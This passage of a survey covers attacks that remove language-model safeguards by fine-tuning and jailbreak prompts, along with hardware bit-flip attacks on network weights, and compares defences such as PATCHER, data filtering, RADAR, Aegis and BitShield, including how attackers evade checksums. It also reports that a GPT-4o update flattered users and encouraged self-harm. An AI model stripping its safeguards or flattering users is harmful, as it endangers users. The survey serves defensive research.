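PATCHER also made the model more resistant to jailbreak prompts. Under GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, the rate of harmful answers was 53.5% with ordinary safety training, 47.0% with LAT and 15.0% with PATCHER. Under PAIR, in which another language model writes the prompts, PATCHER and LAT performed about equally, at 53.5% and 55.0%. Zhang, He and colleagues saw a similar benefit in image classifiers. The main fine-tuning comparison did not include LAT, so it does not show how well LAT protects against fine-tuning.

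PATCHER's results are encouraging, but they come from its developers, and TAR and RepNoise also looked strong in their own developers' tests. Hossain and colleagues did not test PATCHER. They retrained three models with each of seven other defences, and none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

In the same study, defences did better against a weaker attacker. When Hossain and colleagues limited fine-tuning to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and adjusted the defences' settings for this weaker attack, a defence called Booster lowered one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength fine-tuning, the scores stayed at 0.82 or higher. Such training may therefore help when owners accidentally damage their model's safeguards, even if it does not stop a determined attacker.

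### Knowledge the model never learned

These failures probably occur because safety training changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues found that TAR and RepNoise models recovered suppressed abilities after training on unrelated or harmless data. That data could not have taught these abilities, so the models must have kept them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead tried to prevent models from learning harmful knowledge in the first place. They removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Filtering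 did not clearly reduce the models' general abilities.

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, with and without LAT, to models trained on unfiltered data. The two versions performed about equally well overall, but the one with LAT tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Both quickly lost their protection when fine-tuned, even on text unrelated to biology. This supports the claim more directly than the misdirection experiment does, because adversarial training added some resistance to prompts, yet the protection still did not survive changes to the weights. However, they also cite earlier work in which LAT modestly improved resistance to tampering with weights.

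A model trained on filtered data can still answer using the missing information if a prompt supplies it. Circuit breaking helped to prevent this, and combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone. No combination of the methods resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

Filtering training data also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), it gives lasting protection when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, but not when the aim is to prevent toxic language or make a model refuse harmful requests. These goals depend more on how a model behaves than on what it knows, so filtering cannot replace refusal training.

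### Released weights and weights behind a service

How much these results matter depends on who can change the weights. When a company runs a model as a service, users normally send prompts and receive answers, and the company can filter both. It can also watch for misuse, suspend accounts and replace a faulty model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

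Most safeguards stop working reliably once anyone can download a model's weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that the developer can then no longer control access to the model or its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues add that users can switch off any separate filters, and that the developer cannot recall existing copies. They give the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Fine-tuning attacks target the safeguards in the weights, which are among the few that remain.

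Some services fall between the two cases because they let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. The provider can inspect the training data and test the fine-tuned model, but attackers may disguise harmful data. Someone who stole the weights would be in the same position as someone who downloaded a released model.

Developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the same kinds of defence resist several hundred steps at best when other researchers test them. They also doubt that resisting thousands of steps would hinder attackers much, since such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Obtaining suitable training data could be harder, but nobody yet knows how much that would slow an attacker.

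*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of a released model's safety, because people who run the model themselves can also manipulate its prompts and internal activations, which takes fewer resources than fine-tuning.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. The tags do not show how well those safeguards had worked or whether the original developers had used adversarial training.

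A developer can instead assume that the safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, by fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models at the time. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Such a test shows how dangerous the model could become if someone changed its weights, but it does not make the weights harder to change.

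## Defences that detect or repair altered weights

A defender can check a network's weights against a correct copy. This is rarely possible for inputs, because a picture sent to a classifier is usually new and the operator has no clean version of it. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so the owner can store a copy or a short fingerprint of them. Comparing the weights in use with that record can reveal any change, however the attacker chose it.

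A cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a whole file, can serve as the fingerprint. Two different files could in theory have the same hash, but nobody can find such a pair in practice if the hash is a modern one. Checking often enough is difficult because the computer has to read every weight each time. A check when the program starts would miss Yao and colleagues' attack, which changes working memory later. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) note in *RADAR* that such an attack can also get around occasional checks.

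A matching fingerprint shows that the weights are the ones the owner recorded, but not that they were good to begin with, so it does not protect against a dishonest trainer. Anyone who downloads a released language model can also skip the check. These defences are for owners who run a network themselves on hardware an attacker might reach.

### Checksums over groups of weights

RADAR checks the weights each time the processor fetches them from main memory. It divides each layer's 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum M, and keeps two bits of the result:

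S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The symbol ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod 2" is 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Suppose the weights in a group add up to 300, which gives S_A = 1 and S_B = 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 3, the weight becomes −125 and the sum falls to 172. S_B becomes 1, which doesn't match the stored value of 0.

Flipping a weight's top bit changes the sum by 128, so an odd number of these flips always changes S_B. Two flips in the same direction change S_A instead, while two in opposite directions cancel out. To prevent this cancellation, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the signs of some weights before adding them, and builds each group from weights that are far apart in memory.

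Li and colleagues focused on the top bit because Rakin and colleagues' attack nearly always chose it. Of the 1,000 bits the attack chose to flip in each network, all were top bits in ResNet-20 and 913 were top bits in ResNet-18.

When a group of weights fails the check, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. Most weights are already close to zero, so this does less harm than leaving one very large wrong weight in place. The table shows accuracy after ten chosen bit flips.

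| Network and data | Weights per group | Before attack | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract gives a recovered accuracy of more than 69% for ResNet-18, but the highest accuracy in the paper's results for ten flips is 66.33%. Loading a clean copy of the weights would restore full accuracy but interrupt the service for longer.

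With smaller groups, a repair loses fewer good weights but the method needs more storage. With groups of 512 weights, ResNet-18 needed 5.6 KB for the stored bits and took 1.83% longer to run in a simulation. A standard error-detecting code, the cyclic redundancy check, needed 36.4 KB and added almost 10% to the running time.

Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the secret key or the grouping. When the attacker made ten more flips to hide the first ten, detection became much worse if groups consisted of neighbouring weights, but hardly changed if the weights came from far apart. An attacker who avoided the top bit needed about 30 flips instead of ten to do the same damage, and storing a third bit makes it possible to detect those flips.

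These defences work only if the attacker cannot take over the operating system or reach the processor's memory, where RADAR keeps its reference. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most such defences protect only the quantised weights, not the few high-precision values where flipping a bit does the most harm.

### Answers from randomly chosen layers

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is designed to work without a secure place to store a reference. It limits how many answers altered weights can affect, rather than looking for the alterations. It adds small classifiers, called exits, to the hidden layers, and each exit can answer from the activations at its layer. For each input, the program picks a few exits at random (three for CIFAR-10) and uses the answer from the first one whose confidence is above a threshold. Changes to weights in later layers cannot affect that answer.

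Wang and colleagues leave the original weights unchanged and train only the added classifiers, partly on activations from a copy of the network with damaging bits flipped. They contrast this with adversarial training, which they say earlier work had "proved" unable to stop bit flips. One of the two papers they cite is Rakin and colleagues' first study, but its training experiment altered weights, not images, so it does not show whether ordinary adversarial training stops bit flips.

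Aegis mainly defends against attacks that force a chosen wrong answer while leaving other answers intact. Wang and colleagues tested three of these attacks on two architectures and four datasets, with a limit of 50 bit flips. The table gives the range of success rates across the eight combinations of architecture and dataset. In the last column, the attacker knows everything about the defence except its random choices.

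| Attack | No defence | Aegis | Aegis, known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through the last layer (TBT) | 64.1–100% | 10.1–36.0% | 27.0–58.1% |
| Backdoor through any layer (ProFlip) | 77.4–99.1% | 15.6–33.9% | 25.8–43.6% |
| One chosen input (TA-LBF) | 51.8–100% | 0.3–20.1% | 10.2–60.8% |

Aegis helps even when the attacker knows about it, but an attack that works up to 60% of the time is still a serious threat. Wang and colleagues say they aimed to make attacks harder, not impossible. In a test on real memory, ten bit flips created a backdoor that worked 77.8% of the time without Aegis and 2.0% with it.

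Aegis reduced clean accuracy by 0.28 to 1.96 percentage points. The added classifiers increased the size of one VGG-16 network from 58.3 to 65.6 MB and that of a small ResNet from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. Because many inputs leave the network early, the average running time on two small devices fell to between 46% and 59% of the original.

Aegis gives much less protection against an attack meant only to destroy accuracy by damaging high-precision values. Abumandour and colleagues found that it raised the median number of flips needed on ResNet-18 from four to six, because errors in the early layers reached nearly every exit.

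### A second look at Aegis

In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) re-examined the defence as coursework at the University of Toronto. They trained ResNet-32 and VGG-16 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then trained the added classifiers on MNIST in three ways: with simulated bit flips, without them, and with rotated, blurred or otherwise changed images instead.

With 50 flips, ProFlip succeeded 13.4% to 22.4% of the time against the versions trained on bit flips, and 10.6% to 12.7% of the time against those trained on changed images. Training on changed images gave better protection for all four base networks, which suggests that simulating bit flips is not essential. Saragih and colleagues did not report how often the attack succeeded on the networks without Aegis, so their figures do not show how much the random exits contributed.

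They also found that the exits were used unevenly on MNIST, with ResNet producing most of its outputs from early layers. Digits are easy to classify, so an early exit often reaches the confidence needed to stop there. This makes it easier to predict which layer will produce the output, although they did not test whether an attacker could benefit.

The same study tested the networks against input attacks made with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues. All accuracies in the table are for the networks trained on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

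| Network | Largest pixel change | No Aegis | Aegis | Aegis without bit-flip training | Exits trained on changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 0.10 | 94.7% | 86.0% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-32 | 0.20 | 36.9% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.10 | 93.3% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 87.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.20 | 41.7% | 19.1% | 13.7% | 46.9% |

Adding Aegis made both networks less robust to these input changes. Saragih and colleagues attribute much of this to the bit-flip training, but the versions without it mostly did worse in this table, so the added exits seem a likelier cause. In the networks that started from CIFAR-10, bit-flip training did lower accuracy under attack. The undefended versions of those networks were tested on CIFAR-10 images and the defended ones on digits, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of Aegis as a whole. These results are modest evidence because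 they come from one simple attack and one easy dataset, but they give no sign that a defence for weights also protects against altered inputs.

### Checking the program as well as the weights

Some companies compile a network into a standalone program that contains both its weights and the instructions for running it. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) examined 13 such programs in *BITSHIELD* and found that, on average, 2.88% of the instruction bits could each reduce accuracy to chance level when flipped. A weight check inside the program is also made of instructions, so an attacker could damage the check itself.

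BitShield looks for signs of damage in how the network reaches each answer. It computes how the last layer's weights would have to change to move the network's output towards equal probabilities for every class, then adds up the sizes of those changes. Before release, the owner records the range of this total on the training data. BitShield raises an alarm if a later total falls well outside that range.

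BitShield also computes a checksum of the program's instructions and uses it in this calculation, so altered instructions produce a wrong result. It runs further checks before each layer and stops the program if the instructions have changed.

Chen and colleagues simulated attackers who had full knowledge of the network and the defence. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without detection or a crash. The defence reduced the success rate from 100% to zero for attacks on the program's instructions, and from 96.24% to 7.48% for attacks on weights. The rate for weights rose to 15.29% when attackers tried hardest to avoid detection. The few attacks on weights that succeeded still did substantial damage, leaving accuracy at 54.10% on average.

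BitShield stopped 97.51% of attacks and made the programs 2.47% slower on average. The slowdown was 8.22% for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make the calculation longer. About a third of the attacks counted as stopped never took place, because the attacker found no suitable bits to flip in the simulated memory. More attacks might have gone ahead on memory more prone to bit flips.

### Moving the weights around

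An attacker who wants to flip particular bits needs to know where they are in memory. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) makes those positions unpredictable by adding layers that pass their input on unchanged and units whose weights are all zero. The network still computes the same function, but its original weights move to new positions, so a flip aimed at a critical bit usually hits a harmless one. The owner can choose a new random arrangement every few minutes, before an attacker has time to work out the old one.

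On ImageNet, ten chosen bit flips reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 from 75.84% to 0.10%, while the protected network's accuracy stayed at 75.85%. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded at least 76% of the time without the defence and at most 21.4% with it. The defence added 6.6% to the running time of a ResNet-20.

Yan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but not the random arrangement, and flipped many bits around each original target. Two of the five networks lost about nine percentage points of accuracy at the worst setting, although the paper reports no significant loss. The defence also depends on random flips being harmless, but Abumandour and colleagues showed that this is untrue for high-precision values.

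### What error-correcting memory can and cannot do

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each block of data, usually enough to repair one wrong bit and sometimes to detect two. A basic code that repairs one wrong bit needs 7 extra bits for 64 bits of data. Seven bits are enough because they can represent 128 cases, and the code has to distinguish only 72: an error in any one of the 71 bits, or no error.

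Error-correcting memory works well against random faults, because two rarely occur in the same block. An attacker who causes several errors in one block can exceed what the code can repair or even detect. Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues cite demonstrations that error-correcting memory does not fully prevent such attacks. The University of Toronto attack on a graphics card is another demonstration. Error correction still makes attacks harder, but Wang and colleagues note that some small devices lack it.

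Error correction also cannot detect a change made through an ordinary write. When someone edits a model file or overwrites the weights in memory, the hardware computes new check bits to match the new values.

### Why an adversarial example passes these checks

An adversarial example makes a network give a wrong answer without altering its weights, so checksums still match and error-correcting memory has nothing to repair. ObfusBFA does not change the function f(·; θ), so it cannot change the network's robust accuracy.

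BitShield's alarm does depend on the input, so it could in principle react to an adversarial example. But for a standard last layer, the number it checks is

‖y − u‖₁ · ‖φ‖₁

where φ is the list of activations entering that layer and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. With ten classes and complete confidence in one of them, the first factor is 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, whichever class it is. A confident wrong answer therefore looks like a confident right one unless the activations are unusually large or small. When Chen and colleagues gave two protected networks pictures from other datasets, the alarm reacted to only 1.32% and 0.01% of them.

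A system that faces attacks on both its inputs and its weights needs separate protection for each. Adversarial training, or another defence against altered inputs, has to come first because it determines the weights. The owner can then record a fingerprint of the finished network, including its high-precision values and program code, and check it while the network runs. If a defence changes the function the network computes, as Aegis does, the owner needs to measure robust accuracy again.

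When a defence detects altered weights, reloading a clean copy is safer for an adversarially trained network than RADAR's repair, which sets weights to zero. Yu and colleagues showed that weight changes can remove input robustness while leaving clean accuracy intact. Setting weights to zero might do the same, and Li and colleagues measured only clean accuracy after the repair. BitShield's tests also did not count weight changes that removed robustness but lowered accuracy by less than 3%.
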